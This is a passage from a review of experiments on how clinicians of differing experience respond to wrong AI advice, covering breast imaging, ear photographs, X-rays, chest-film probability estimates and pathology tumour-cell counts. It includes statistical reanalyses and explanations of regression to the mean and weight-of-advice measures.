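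Experiments with mock jurors suggest that the legal worry is reasonable. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study in which more than 1,300 people judged radiologists who had missed an abnormality. In the brain bleed case, just over 56% sided with the patient when no AI was involved, compared with nearly three quarters when an AI had found the bleed that the radiologist missed. Telling participants about the AI's error rates made them more lenient.

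In a later experiment with 282 people, reported in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, nearly 75% found that a radiologist who read the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, had failed in their duty of care. When the radiologist had also read the scan before seeing the flag, 53% said so. The Munich readers, like the radiologist in the first case, saw the AI's marks before reading the scans themselves.

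German courts decide malpractice cases without juries and rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. But German physicians also seem to judge a colleague more harshly for rejecting sound AI advice. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, asked 248 of them to judge a doctor whose patient was harmed after chemotherapy. When the AI had recommended the standard dose, they rated accepting its advice 6.03 out of 7 for reasonableness and rejecting it 5.31. The case concerned treatment, and a radiologist who dismisses a mark on a scan may be judged differently.

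Manufacturers' disclaimers may add to the pressure. Kim and colleagues write that certified AI products commonly carry disclaimers that pass legal responsibility to the user. They cite van Leeuwen, Hedderich and colleagues (2024), whose *How AI should be used in radiology* found disclaimers in 56 of 139 products' statements of intended use. That count included every kind of warning, not only those about legal responsibility. *Radiologist burnout* reports that some hospitals also keep the AI's findings permanently with the stored images, which leaves a record of any disagreement.

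The neuroradiologists showed no sign of legal pressure in the experiment, where they recommended slightly fewer follow-ups with the AI than without it, but no patient could sue them over these readings. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian, 2026) surveyed 65 radiologists who used a brain-bleed detector at work. Only 3.1% trusted the AI when it contradicted their first impression, while 32.3% felt legally vulnerable if they overrode it. The share who felt vulnerable was 26.1% among neuroradiologists and 35.7% among the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

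## Students, residents and primary care physicians given wrong advice

The Munich aneurysm study included only three residents, but other experiments have given wrong advice to larger groups of people in training or working outside the relevant specialty. Less experienced participants usually did worse when the advice was wrong, but the size of the gap varied widely. The studies also defined experience differently, as a completed rotation in one, years of work in another and a professional qualification in a third.

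### Breast imaging reports with a wrong risk estimate

In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) asked 20 radiology residents to judge 15 invented breast cases. ChatGPT-4 Turbo wrote each case as a text report with the patient's history and mammography or ultrasound findings, and two breast radiologists checked it. The residents saw no images. Each report came with an AI estimate of cancer risk, given as a percentage with a short interpretation. The residents assigned a BI-RADS category and chose a next step, such as a biopsy or a return to annual screening.

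Every case had two versions, one with a risk estimate that fitted the findings and one with an estimate at least 33 percentage points away from that. Half of the residents saw each version. Right and wrong estimates therefore accompanied the same cases, so the cases with wrong estimates could not be harder or easier than those with right ones, as they may have been in the Cologne mammography study.

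Ten of the residents were in their first three years of training. The other ten were in their fourth or fifth year and had all completed a rotation in breast radiology. In the table, each arrow runs from accuracy when the estimate was right to accuracy when it was wrong.

| Type of case | Early-stage: category | Early-stage: next step | Advanced: category | Advanced: next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
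| Benign | 60% → 48% | 76% → 48% | 88% → 92% | 96% → 92% |
| Intermediate | 68% → 52% | 64% → 40% | 92% → 88% | 88% → 80% |
| Malignant | 44% → 16% | 92% → 48% | 84% → 76% | 88% → 96% |
| All | 57% → 39% | 77% → 45% | 88% → 85% | 91% → 89% |

Wrong estimates hardly affected the advanced residents. They also seem to have recognised the errors, because their median confidence in the estimates fell from five out of five to one, while the early-stage residents' fell only from four to three. The early-stage residents' performance dropped most on malignant cases, where they chose the right next step in 23 of 25 readings when the estimate was right and in 12 of 25 when it was too low. The drop on benign cases was smaller, but 25 readings per figure are too few to show that falsely reassuring estimates did more harm than falsely alarming ones.

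Wrong advice did not cause all of the early-stage residents' errors. Even with a correct high-risk estimate, they put only 11 of 25 malignant cases in category 4 or 5, and only a lack of skill can explain their 14 errors on the rest. With a wrong estimate, they made 21 errors. If they would have made at least 14 errors without any estimate, wrong advice added at most seven.

The early-stage residents' management decisions are harder to interpret. With right estimates, they managed 92% of the malignant cases correctly, although they categorised fewer than half of them correctly. They may have recommended a biopsy because the estimate was high, without being able to tell from the report why the lesion was suspicious. If so, much of the fall to 48% with wrong estimates would come from losing that help. Nobody judged the cases without an estimate, so the harm to these residents' management decisions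 across all cases could be anything up to 32 percentage points. By the same reasoning, the advanced residents' maximum loss is estimated at about one point.

Dusunceli Atman and colleagues calculated that advanced residents' odds of following a wrong estimate were about one eleventh of early-stage residents' odds. That figure exaggerates the difference in susceptibility because it counts every answer that matched the AI's error, even if the resident would have made that error alone. Comparing the two groups' drops is fairer, though rough. For the next step, the early-stage residents' drop was 31 points larger, about 3.4 standard errors, which is hard to attribute to chance even though the calculation treats every answer as independent. For the BI-RADS category, the difference was 16 points, only about 1.6 standard errors.

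The advanced residents resisted low estimates, whereas experienced mammogram readers in the Nottingham study missed many cancers that the AI had missed. But the Ankara residents didn't have to find the lesion, because each report already described it.

### Three wrong answers about eardrums

In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (2025), Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues tested 259 medical students and primary care physicians in Sweden on middle-ear infections in children. The participants looked at 21 photographs of eardrums and decided whether each eardrum was normal, acutely infected, or had fluid behind it without acute infection. The distinction matters because physicians often prescribe antibiotics for an acute infection. Immediately afterwards, the participants saw the same photographs in a new order, with probabilities that they thought came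 from an AI system. One of the researchers had made up the probabilities, which favoured the right diagnosis for 18 photographs and a wrong one for three, an accuracy of 86%.

| | Medical students | Up to 5 years' work | 6–10 years | 11 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 73 | 78 | 74 | 34 |
| Correct, all 21 images | 64% → 74% | 61% → 73% | 64% → 75% | 69% → 80% |
| Correct, 18 images with right advice | 69% → 83% | 64% → 81% | 67% → 83% | 71% → 87% |
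| Correct, 3 images with wrong advice | 35% → 17% | 40% → 24% | 42% → 27% | 56% → 36% |
| Technological impact | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Automation bias ratio | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.9 |

Technological impact compares the chance of an error without the AI to the chance of an error with it. Over all participants, errors fell from 36% of readings to 25%, which gives 1.4, and any value above 1 means that the AI did more good than harm. The automation bias ratio covers only the readings that participants had right on their own and the AI then contradicted:

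automation bias ratio = correct readings given up ÷ correct readings kept

Across the whole study, participants gave up 174 such readings and kept 148, a ratio of 1.2.

Technological impact was the same for the most and least experienced physicians because it mostly reflects the 18 images on which the AI's advice was right. On those images, physicians with up to five years of work and those with at least 11 each gained about three correct answers on average. On the three images with wrong advice, the less experienced physicians lost about half an answer and the more experienced ones slightly more. An AI that is right six times out of seven can have the same overall effect on two groups even if one is much more prone to follow its errors. Only the automation bias ratio could show such a difference, and it fell steadily with experience, from 1.4 among students to 0.9 among the most experienced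 physicians.

Wrong suggestions also misled the most experienced physicians. Their ratio of 0.9 means that they gave up about 47% of the correct readings that the AI contradicted, compared with about 55% among physicians with up to five years of work and 58% among students. The most experienced group's accuracy on the three images fell by 20 percentage points, slightly more than in any other group. Hedman and colleagues mistakenly conclude from the 0.9 that wrong suggestions did not mislead this group, but a ratio below 1 means only that these physicians kept more correct readings than they gave up.

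Experience may still have offered a little protection. The most experienced physicians lost 36% of their unaided accuracy on these images, and students lost 51%. But the most experienced group had only about 57 correct readings that wrong advice could change, and the eight-point difference between them and the least experienced physicians could easily be due to chance. All the readings also come from the same three photographs, one of which showed a severely deformed eardrum.

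These photographs were hard even without the AI. The students' unaided accuracy of 35% is about what guessing among three diagnoses would produce, so some of the correct readings they gave up were probably lucky guesses. People also change their answers for no particular reason. According to the study's counts, participants abandoned about 9% of their correct readings even when the AI agreed with them. But neither guessing nor such inconsistency would push the students' accuracy down to 17%, so the wrong advice clearly had an effect.

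### Radiographers and students reading X-rays

Radiographers take X-rays, and some also write reports on what they show. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, recruited 40 qualified radiographers and 54 students, most of them in the UK and Ireland, to look for abnormalities in X-rays of the arm and hand. They used a real AI system that had done well in laboratory tests but was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations from a hospital in Australia. It gave one wrong diagnosis with a confidence score of 99.3%.

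Each participant judged three randomly assigned examinations, first unaided, then with a heat map showing which areas of the images had influenced the AI, and finally with the AI's diagnosis and its percentage confidence. When the AI was wrong, the students' accuracy fell by 9.6 percentage points, from 59.0% to 49.4%, and the radiographers' fell by 4.3 points, from 68.6% to 64.3%. When the AI was right, both groups improved by similar amounts, 13.0 points for students and 14.7 for radiographers.

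The students' accuracy seems to have fallen about twice as much as the radiographers', but this depends on the method of averaging. Rainey and colleagues calculated a percentage for each examination and then averaged the percentages, so an examination that few people saw counted as much as one that many saw. When all the decisions are pooled instead, accuracy fell by about six percentage points for students (from 81 of 146 correct to 26 of 53) and about four for radiographers (from 66 of 109 to 22 of 39). There were too few final decisions for either method to provide good evidence that qualified radiographers are less susceptible.

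The totals before and after the AI's advice differ because participants gave their unaided answers for each image but their final answers for a whole examination, which usually has several views. A fracture may be visible in one view and not in another, so seeing all the views could have improved their accuracy regardless of the AI's advice. The measured drops in accuracy may therefore understate the harm from wrong advice in both groups.

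There is better evidence that students were more willing than radiographers to change their minds. Students reported doing so after 32.7% of the AI's diagnoses, compared with 19.3% for radiographers. But correct advice helped the students no more than it helped the radiographers, so the extra changes apparently brought them little benefit. Students also reported more trust in the AI while using it, although both groups trusted it less by the end.

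### Physicians with ChatGPT's diagnoses

A randomised trial in Pakistan might have shown whether experience protects qualified doctors from a language model's errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

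The physicians who received these errors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% in the other group, an adjusted difference of 14 points. These scores include three cases on which both groups received sound advice. If the errors did no harm on those cases, the difference on the other three was about 28 points. As in the Ankara study, the difference combines the harm from wrong advice with the loss of correct advice, because no group worked without recommendations.

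Qazi and colleagues' abstract gives no results by seniority or specialty, and the trial's public registration, Akhtar and colleagues' *Trust or Verify?* (2025), lists no such comparison among its outcomes. With 22 physicians in each arm, a comparison of juniors and seniors would have detected only a very large difference. The trial shows that a medical degree and a course on AI together don't prevent this kind of error, but it offers no evidence about whether more experience would.

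### Years of work and practice at the task

Hedman and colleagues acknowledge that their groups reflect years of clinical work rather than practice in diagnosing ear infections. A physician can work for 20 years and rarely examine an eardrum, and the unaided scores suggest that experience and diagnostic skill are only loosely related. Medical students who had completed their ear, nose and throat course got 64% of the images right, the same as physicians with six to ten years' work. The most experienced group reached only 69%.

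The radiographers' qualification is a similarly loose measure of skill in interpreting X-rays. Rainey and colleagues didn't record how much practice each participant had in interpreting X-rays rather than taking them, and the radiographers were not significantly more accurate than the students. The residents in Ankara differed far more in skill. When shown correct estimates, the advanced residents assigned the right category in 88% of cases and the early-stage residents in 57%.

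Experience gave large protection from wrong advice in Ankara, where the experienced group was much better at the task, and small or doubtful protection in the other two studies, where the experienced group was only slightly better. This is consistent with readers resisting wrong advice by checking it against what they know about the particular problem, and with seniority helping only as far as it brings that knowledge. The Cologne and Munich studies, which found clearer signs of protection, also grouped their readers by time spent in mammography and neuroradiology, not by years in medicine.

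But there are only three studies, and they differ in other ways. The Ankara residents read text while the others looked at images, and the researchers there made the wrong estimates contradict the written findings. The study also can't separate the effect of the rotation from that of seniority, because every advanced resident had completed the rotation and spent at least three years in training. General gains in judgment or confidence over those years would have produced the same result.

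*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of wound diagnosis that comes closer to separating them. In that study, certified training and physician-level experience each reduced agreement with wrong AI advice, but neither eliminated it. In the paper's own experiment, 21 clinicians decided whether to refer children for an autism evaluation. When the AI was wrong, clinicians who had completed their medical training were right in four of six decisions and trainees in none of four. The interaction was statistically significant (p = 0.031), but ten decisions are too few to support a firm conclusion. One of the two cases used for these decisions also mistakenly included a sentence stating that the child had autism. Four of the six clinicians who saw that case with the AI's wrong suggestion still got it wrong, as did three of the six who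 saw it without the AI.

Physicians can be misled even in their own specialty. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave dermatology questions to 46 physicians working in that field, 20 of whom had at least ten years' experience after residency. The physicians answered each question alone and then saw a language model's answer with passages from the guidelines or textbook it had used. When the model contradicted a correct answer, the physicians abandoned their answer in 17 of 48 cases (35%). That is a smaller share than among the Swedish physicians, but the tasks are too different for a direct comparison.

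Most of the reversals came when the physicians thought a cited passage supported the model's answer. They gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 such cases, but in only two of 25 when they saw no support. Relevant-looking citations may lead specialists to abandon what they know. However, the physicians rated the passages after seeing the model's answer, so those already inclined to accept it may have judged its citations more favorably. The questions covered many areas of dermatology, including rare and genetic diseases, so even a physician with a long career may have had little practice with the disease in a given question.

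A better test would compare residents in the same year of training who have and haven't completed the relevant rotation. If the rotation matters most, those who have completed it should resist wrong advice better. The residents would also need to judge the cases without AI advice, so that researchers could tell whether the rotation had made them less susceptible or simply more accurate.

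## 140 radiologists reading chest X-rays: neither years nor measured skill predicted who was harmed

In several of the imaging experiments so far, the most experienced group had five members or fewer. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) used a much larger experiment to estimate how much AI helped or harmed each of 140 radiologists. The effects varied a good deal between radiologists, but neither years of experience nor specialisation in chest imaging predicted them, and measured skill predicted them weakly if at all.

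### Fifteen probabilities for each X-ray

The experiment used chest X-rays of 324 patients from Stanford University's healthcare system. For each X-ray, the radiologists gave the probability, from 0 to 100, of each of 15 findings, such as an enlarged heart, a collapsed lung or a broken rib. When they had AI assistance, they also saw the probabilities from CheXpert, a model trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays. These were the model's real predictions, including its errors.

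Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so Yu and colleagues compared the radiologists' answers with the average answer of five chest specialists, each with at least ten years' experience. If the five specialists gave 91, 92, 92, 100 and 100, the reference probability was 95. A radiologist's error is the distance from the reference, and the effect of the AI is the change in that error:

effect of AI = error without AI − error with AI

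If the reference is 95 and a radiologist answers 80 without the AI and 90 with it, the errors are 15 and 5, so the effect is +10. A negative effect means the AI made the radiologist's answers worse.

The experiment had two designs. In one, 107 radiologists from companies that read scans remotely for hospitals each read 30 X-rays with AI and 30 different ones without it. In the other, 33 radiologists from Vinmec, a Vietnamese healthcare group, read the same 60 X-rays with and without AI, with at least two weeks between readings of the same X-ray. The first design rules out memory of earlier readings, but by chance some radiologists will have had easier X-rays in one condition than in the other. The second design removes that source of noise.

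Averaged over all 15 findings, the effect on individual radiologists ranged from −1.295 to 1.440 points on a 100-point scale. Gaining or losing a point could move a radiologist well up or down the ranking, because their unaided errors ranged only from about 6 to 14 points and the middle half of the group lay within two points of each other. The averages are small partly because many of the findings are rare and radiologists rule them out easily. On the broader question of whether an X-ray was abnormal, the effects ranged from −8.9 to 5.6.

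### Years of experience, specialty and past use of AI

Of the 140 radiologists, 136 answered a survey about their background. They had between one and 45 years of experience, with a mean of 9.6, as Rajpurkar records in *Reporting Summary* (2024), a form published with the study. Thirty-five of them specialised in chest imaging, and 73 had used AI tools before.

Yu and colleagues split the radiologists at the median of six years' experience and used this split, specialty and past AI use to predict how AI affected each radiologist. They fitted the model to half of the radiologists, predicted the effects for the other half, and then swapped the halves, so that no radiologist's own results went into the prediction. For comparison, they also divided the radiologists by their actual effects to show what an ideal predictor would find.

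| How the radiologists were divided | Average effect, lower group | Average effect, higher group |
|---|---|---|
| By actual effect (ideal predictor) | −0.357 | 0.472 |
| By effect predicted from experience, specialty and AI use | 0.091 | 0.070 |

Together, the three characteristics separated the groups by only 0.02 points, and in the wrong direction, while an ideal predictor would have separated them by 0.83 points. None of the three worked on its own either. Yu and colleagues also tested each characteristic on each of the 15 findings, and only one of these 45 comparisons had a p-value below 0.05 before correction for the number of tests, fewer than the roughly two expected by chance.

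These results don't prove that experience is irrelevant. The 95% range for each predicted group extends about 0.32 points either side of its average. If the two groups are treated as independent, the true gap between them could be as large as 0.4 to 0.5 points, or about half of the ideal gap. The researchers also chose the experiment's size to detect the AI's average effect, and detecting a difference between groups takes more data.

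The participants were also all working radiologists, whereas the Cologne and Munich studies included beginners. The experiment mostly compared established radiologists with more established ones, so it provides little evidence about trainees. The split at six years puts someone with seven years' experience in the same group as someone with 45.

The result for specialty is harder to reconcile with the idea that practice at the particular task protects readers, because chest specialists should have been better able than other radiologists to judge the AI's output. But general radiologists also read chest X-rays routinely, so the specialists may have had less of an advantage than neuroradiologists have with brain aneurysms.

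### Why weak readers can seem to gain the most

Years of experience are only a rough guide to skill, so Yu and colleagues also measured skill directly, using each radiologist's error without the AI. Weaker radiologists at first seemed to gain far more from the AI, with each additional point of unaided error associated with 0.357 points more benefit, a highly significant result. But regression to the mean can produce this pattern even when an AI has no effect. Someone who does unusually badly on one test has probably had some bad luck, and will tend to do better on the next.

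Suppose four radiologists are equally skilled, with a long-run average error of 10 points. Each reads two sets of X-rays unaided, and luck raises or lowers their error on each set by two points. They then read the second set again with an AI that doesn't affect their accuracy, and this time luck neither raises nor lowers their error.

| Radiologist | Unaided error, set 1 | Unaided error, set 2 | Error with AI, set 2 | Apparent effect of AI |
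|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 12 | 10 | +2 |
| B | 12 | 8 | 10 | −2 |
| C | 8 | 12 | 10 | +2 |
| D | 8 | 8 | 10 | −2 |

A researcher who uses only set 2 will classify A and C as weak readers and B and D as strong ones. The AI will seem to have helped both weak readers by two points and harmed both strong readers by two points, even though it had no effect.

Split sampling solves the problem by measuring skill on set 1 and the effect on set 2. A and B are now the weak readers, and their apparent effects of +2 and −2 average to zero. The apparent effects for C and D also average to zero. Bad luck on set 1 doesn't make bad luck on set 2 more likely, so it can't create a false link between skill and benefit.

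Yu and colleagues also show the problem algebraically. When the same readings supply both measures, the slope of the line relating benefit to unaided error is:

measured slope = (C + N) ÷ (V + N)

C is the covariance between radiologists' true unaided error and the AI's true effect on them, meaning how far the two rise and fall together. V is the variance in true unaided error, and N is the variance due to luck. If skill is unrelated to benefit, C is zero, but the N in the numerator still makes the slope positive. In the invented example, luck accounts for all of the differences, so C and V are both zero and the slope is one. Split sampling removes the N from the numerator. The N in the denominator makes the slope too shallow, which Yu and colleagues corrected for separately.

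To use as much of the data as possible, the researchers measured the AI's effect on one X-ray at a time and the radiologist's skill on all the other X-rays that radiologist had read without AI. The slope relating the two was still positive but no longer statistically significant. The estimated harm to the radiologists with the smallest unaided errors fell from 1.15 points to 0.25, and the 95% range for the new estimate included zero.

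Skill did predict how accurate the radiologists were with the AI. Those who made smaller errors unaided also tended to make smaller errors with assistance, so their ranking by accuracy changed little.

### Which claims about weaker readers this undermines

The problem affects any study that uses the same readings to identify the weaker readers and to measure how much they improved. For example, *Effect of spatial resolution on the diagnostic performance of machine-learning radiomics model*, a lung cancer study, compared two radiologists. The one with the lower unaided score improved significantly with the AI, and the other did not. The study suggests a ceiling effect, where very good readers have little room to improve. Ceiling effects are real, but regression to the mean would produce the same result without one.

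Studies that group readers by seniority avoid this problem, because luck on the test can't change how many years someone has worked. In *Improving pediatric hip fracture detection using deep learning*, AI significantly improved the accuracy of three junior clinicians, who gained more than two senior radiologists did. Regression to the mean doesn't obviously explain the difference, but comparing three people with two is weak evidence.

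Reviews that combine such studies are also limited by their small groups. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* found several studies in which less experienced readers gained more, but many of the experience groups had only one member. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a review of lung nodule detection, reports that AI raised sensitivity by 17.4 percentage points for junior readers and 11 points for senior readers. It warns against concluding that juniors benefit more, because the studies defined "junior" differently and only one reported results for seniors.

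Skill may still matter a little. In the split-sample analysis by Yu and colleagues, unaided error was associated with benefit for three of the 15 findings (p < 0.02), but for none after they corrected for the number of tests. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the data with all 227 radiologists in the wider experiment, also measuring skill on separate cases. Martin counted how often radiologists were on the correct side of 50% and found that less accurate radiologists gained slightly more from the AI, though the result was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.052).

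The association became about twice as strong (p = 0.005) when Martin also accounted for calibration, or how closely a radiologist's average confidence matched their accuracy. Better-calibrated radiologists gained more. The more accurate radiologists were probably better calibrated too, which would have partly masked the association when Martin looked at accuracy alone. But the differences are small, with a one-standard-deviation difference in accuracy going with a difference of about 0.7 percentage points in benefit. Neither association was significant in a subsample of 140 radiologists that roughly corresponds to the group Yu and colleagues studied.

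### Did computer prompts harm the best mammogram readers?

An older analysis suggests that diagnostic software may harm the best readers' performance most. *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) reanalysed an experiment in which 50 readers (30 radiologists, 15 radiographers and five breast clinicians) interpreted 180 mammograms, 60 of which showed cancer, with and without software that marks possible cancers. The original researchers had found no significant overall effect and no sign that the software affected able and less able readers differently.

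Povyakalo and colleagues suspected that benefits and harms had cancelled out. They scored each reader's unaided skill:

discriminating ability = sensitivity + specificity − 1

A reader who recalls women with and without cancer equally often scores zero, and a perfect reader scores one. The 50 readers scored between 0.37 and 0.76. Povyakalo and colleagues classed a cancer as difficult if at least half of the readers had missed it unaided.

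The software raised the sensitivity of the 44 less discriminating readers by 1.6 percentage points on the 45 easier cancers. It lowered the sensitivity of the six most discriminating readers by 14.5 points (95% range 3.4 to 25.7) on the 15 difficult cancers. The software had correctly marked only four of those 15, so these readers may have taken a missing mark as a sign that nothing was wrong.

Regression to the mean could also explain much of the fall. The six readers were classed as the most discriminating partly because of their unaided results on these same cancers. They had caught 36 of 89 (40.4%), compared with 193 of 659 (29.3%) for the other readers. If their 11-point lead had been pure luck, it would have disappeared at the next reading with or without the software, which would account for most of the 14.5-point fall.

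Luck probably doesn't explain their whole lead, but if it explained just under a third of it, or about 3.4 points, the rest of the fall would no longer be statistically significant. Povyakalo and colleagues also chose the dividing line between the two groups after seeing where the software's estimated effect turned negative, which tends to exaggerate the difference. The choice of cancers has the opposite effect, because some that seemed difficult at one reading will seem easier at another. This effect should be smaller, since the difficulty ratings draw on all 50 readers.

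Povyakalo and colleagues thought regression to the mean was unlikely to have had much influence, because the correlation between discriminating ability and unaided sensitivity was not significant (p = 0.08). This argument is weak because a p-value of 0.08 doesn't show that there is no relationship, and the six readers did have a clear lead on the difficult cancers. A better check would be to rank the readers on half of the mammograms and measure the software's effect on the other half.

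The evidence that such software can harm readers in general is firmer. Two further studies by the same research group included many cancers that the software had failed to mark correctly, and radiologists were significantly less sensitive with the software than without it. The claim that the best readers are harmed most needs a test with split sampling, which measures readers' skill and the software's effect on separate cases. In the chest X-ray data, the strongest readers also seemed to be harmed until Yu and colleagues used this method.

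### The size and direction of the AI's error

The AI's accuracy predicted its effect much better than anything about the radiologists did. Yu and colleagues grouped the AI's predictions by how far they were from the reference probability, and then by whether they were too low or too high. In the table, a positive number means the AI reduced the radiologists' error.

| Size of the AI's error | Effect, all predictions | Effect when the AI was too low | Effect when the AI was too high |
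|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 points | 0.7 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| 20 to 40 | −1.5 | 2.7 | −2.9 |
| 40 to 60 | −3.6 | 2.1 | −5.0 |
| 60 to 80 | −6.6 | −3.6 | −7.0 |
| Over 80 | −16.8 | no cases | −16.8 |

Overall, the larger the AI's error, the more harm it did. But predictions up to 60 points too low still helped on average, and the harm from even lower ones could be due to chance.

The likely explanation is that the two kinds of error happen on different X-rays. The AI's large overestimates usually occur when a finding is absent. Most radiologists will already have given a low probability, so any movement toward the AI makes their answer worse. The AI can be 45 points too low only when the reference is at least 45, and on those X-rays the radiologists' own answers may be far off. If the reference is 60, a radiologist estimates 95 and the AI predicts 15, then moving down to 80 cuts the radiologist's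 error from 35 to 20, even though the AI's error is larger. Yu and colleagues warn against inferring how radiologists think from these figures, because the AI's prediction, the reference and the radiologist's own estimate are all related.

The pattern is nearly the reverse of that in the Nottingham mammography study, where the AI's misses did more harm than its false alarms. The difference may be partly because CheXpert gave only a number, so a radiologist who saw a high probability of a lesion had no marked spot to inspect and dismiss.

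### An average effect is not susceptibility

The radiologists' individual effects combine their responses to good and bad advice, so they don't directly measure susceptibility to wrong advice. The AI was within 20 points of the reference for about four fifths of the answers. A radiologist who follows the AI closely might gain one point on each of 80 answers where it is right and lose four points on each of 20 where it is wrong. The average effect would be zero, the same as for a radiologist who ignores the AI completely, even though wrong advice misleads only the first.

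Experience could therefore protect radiologists from the AI's errors without that protection appearing in these results, particularly if experienced radiologists also used its correct advice less. The AI's overall effect may have hidden a similar difference in the Swedish study of ear infections.

Yu and colleagues analysed experience and AI error separately. A more direct test would compare experienced and less experienced radiologists only on X-rays where the AI was badly wrong. But the AI was off by more than 80 points for only 371 of roughly 215,000 answers, so researchers would have to include smaller errors as well. Even then, the test would not show how experience matters in routine practice, where radiologists use the same software for months.

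### Too little weight on the AI, and still misled

On average, the radiologists in this experiment gave the AI too little weight. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) covers all 227 participants and focuses on two broad findings: cloudy areas in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest. The AI, CheXpert, was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. They moved their answers toward its predictions, but their average accuracy did not improve. Offering some of them a $120 bonus for accuracy did not significantly change the AI's effect, which is some reassurance about experiments where nothing is at stake for patients.

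Agarwal and colleagues described how the radiologists combined the AI's prediction with their own opinion using a formula based on odds, where a probability of 20% means odds of 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25:

log of final odds = b × strength of the AI's evidence + d × log of the radiologist's own odds

Someone who combined the evidence correctly would have b and d equal to one. The best-fitting values were 0.26 for b and 0.88 for d. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of a finding at 20%, and the AI's prediction is new evidence that should multiply the odds by ten. The correct answer is about 71%, but a radiologist with these weights would say about 35%.

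Agarwal and colleagues call this automation neglect, the opposite of automation bias. Readers can show automation neglect on average and still give up correct answers when the AI is wrong, because even a small shift toward a wrong prediction makes their answer worse. The weights also varied between radiologists, and 48% did better with the AI than without it.

The radiologists made a second mistake, which explains more of the harm. They treated the AI as an independent opinion, although its prediction came from the same X-ray they were reading. If a radiologist and the AI both respond to the same faint shadow, the AI's prediction adds little to what the radiologist has already considered, and treating it as new evidence counts the shadow twice.

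Agarwal and colleagues estimate that in 22.5% of assessments, the AI's prediction seemed to point one way but, given what the radiologist already knew, should have moved the answer the other way. In those assessments, the AI increased the radiologists' error by 4.2 percentage points. In another quarter, radiologists moved their answers in the right direction but no further than they should have, and the AI reduced their error by 9.5 points. In the rest, they moved in the right direction but risked going too far, and the AI increased their error by 3.2 points. These effects almost exactly cancel out, so the average error hardly changed.

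The AI did the most harm when its prediction was uncertain. When it gave a probability between 20% and 60%, the radiologists raised their estimates on average, although combining the evidence correctly would have lowered them. Agarwal and colleagues also report that the AI harmed radiologists who had been confident that a finding was absent and helped those who had been unsure. Regression to the mean may account for part of that result, because the researchers used the same unaided answers to sort the cases and to measure the AI's effect. A radiologist who estimates a 2% probability at one reading will often give a higher estimate at the next, even without AI.

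## Pathologists estimating tumour cells against a countdown

None of the imaging experiments described so far varied how much time readers had. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 people who work in pathology to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, with a ten-second countdown for half of the images. Participants moved further toward the AI's answer when the countdown was running, but they were no more likely to abandon a correct estimate. More experienced participants relied on the AI less. The measure of reliance used for both the countdown and experience findings also picks up ordinary inconsistency in people's estimates.

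### Twenty images, two readings and a ten-second timer

Laboratories need to know the percentage of tumour cells in a sample because genetic tests work only if the sample contains enough tumour DNA. According to *Estimating Tumor Proportion in Smear Slides for Reliable Molecular Analysis*, overestimating the percentage can cause a false-negative result. Pathologists usually estimate the percentage by eye, since counting cells takes too long, and they often disagree. In *Automated tumor analysis for molecular profiling in lung cancer*, two pathologists differed by more than 20 percentage points on 51 of 136 slides.

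The countdown experiment involved 25 pathologists, two residents and one non-physician member of staff. Fifteen had more than 15 years' experience and only two had less than five. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images unaided, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI system's estimate on the screen. The researchers had trained the AI themselves and left its real errors in place. It detected cells very accurately on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. Participants could also see examples of cells the AI had classified as tumour cells and switch on coloured dots marking every cell it had detected.

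In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) calculated that a person needs about seven seconds to enter an estimate, but they raised the time limit to ten because participants in a pilot found seven too short. When three quarters of the time had passed, the software blurred the image and the AI's output. Participants could still submit an answer after the countdown ended, so every image got an estimate.

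The countdown applied to different images for different participants, so a difference in difficulty between the two sets of ten can't explain its effects. But everyone read without the AI first, so some of the improvement with the AI could come from practice.

### How far an answer moves toward the advice

The usual measure of reliance for numerical answers is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − unaided estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − unaided estimate)

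A reader who ignores the advice scores 0 and one who adopts it scores 1. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* (Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou, 2022) explains that researchers use 0.5 as a benchmark because averaging two estimates gives the best accuracy when the adviser is about as good as the person advised. People usually give other people's advice much less weight than that, but clinicians seem readier to listen to software. The general practitioners Pálfi and colleagues tested gave a cancer risk calculator about as much weight as their own judgment. In *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death in advanced cancer*, clinicians gave an algorithm's advice a weight of 0.44 and another clinician's 0.31.

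The weight of advice can fall below 0 or rise above 1, which makes averages awkward. Rosbach and colleagues used a version that always stays between the two:

reliance = |final − unaided| ÷ (|final − AI| + |final − unaided|)

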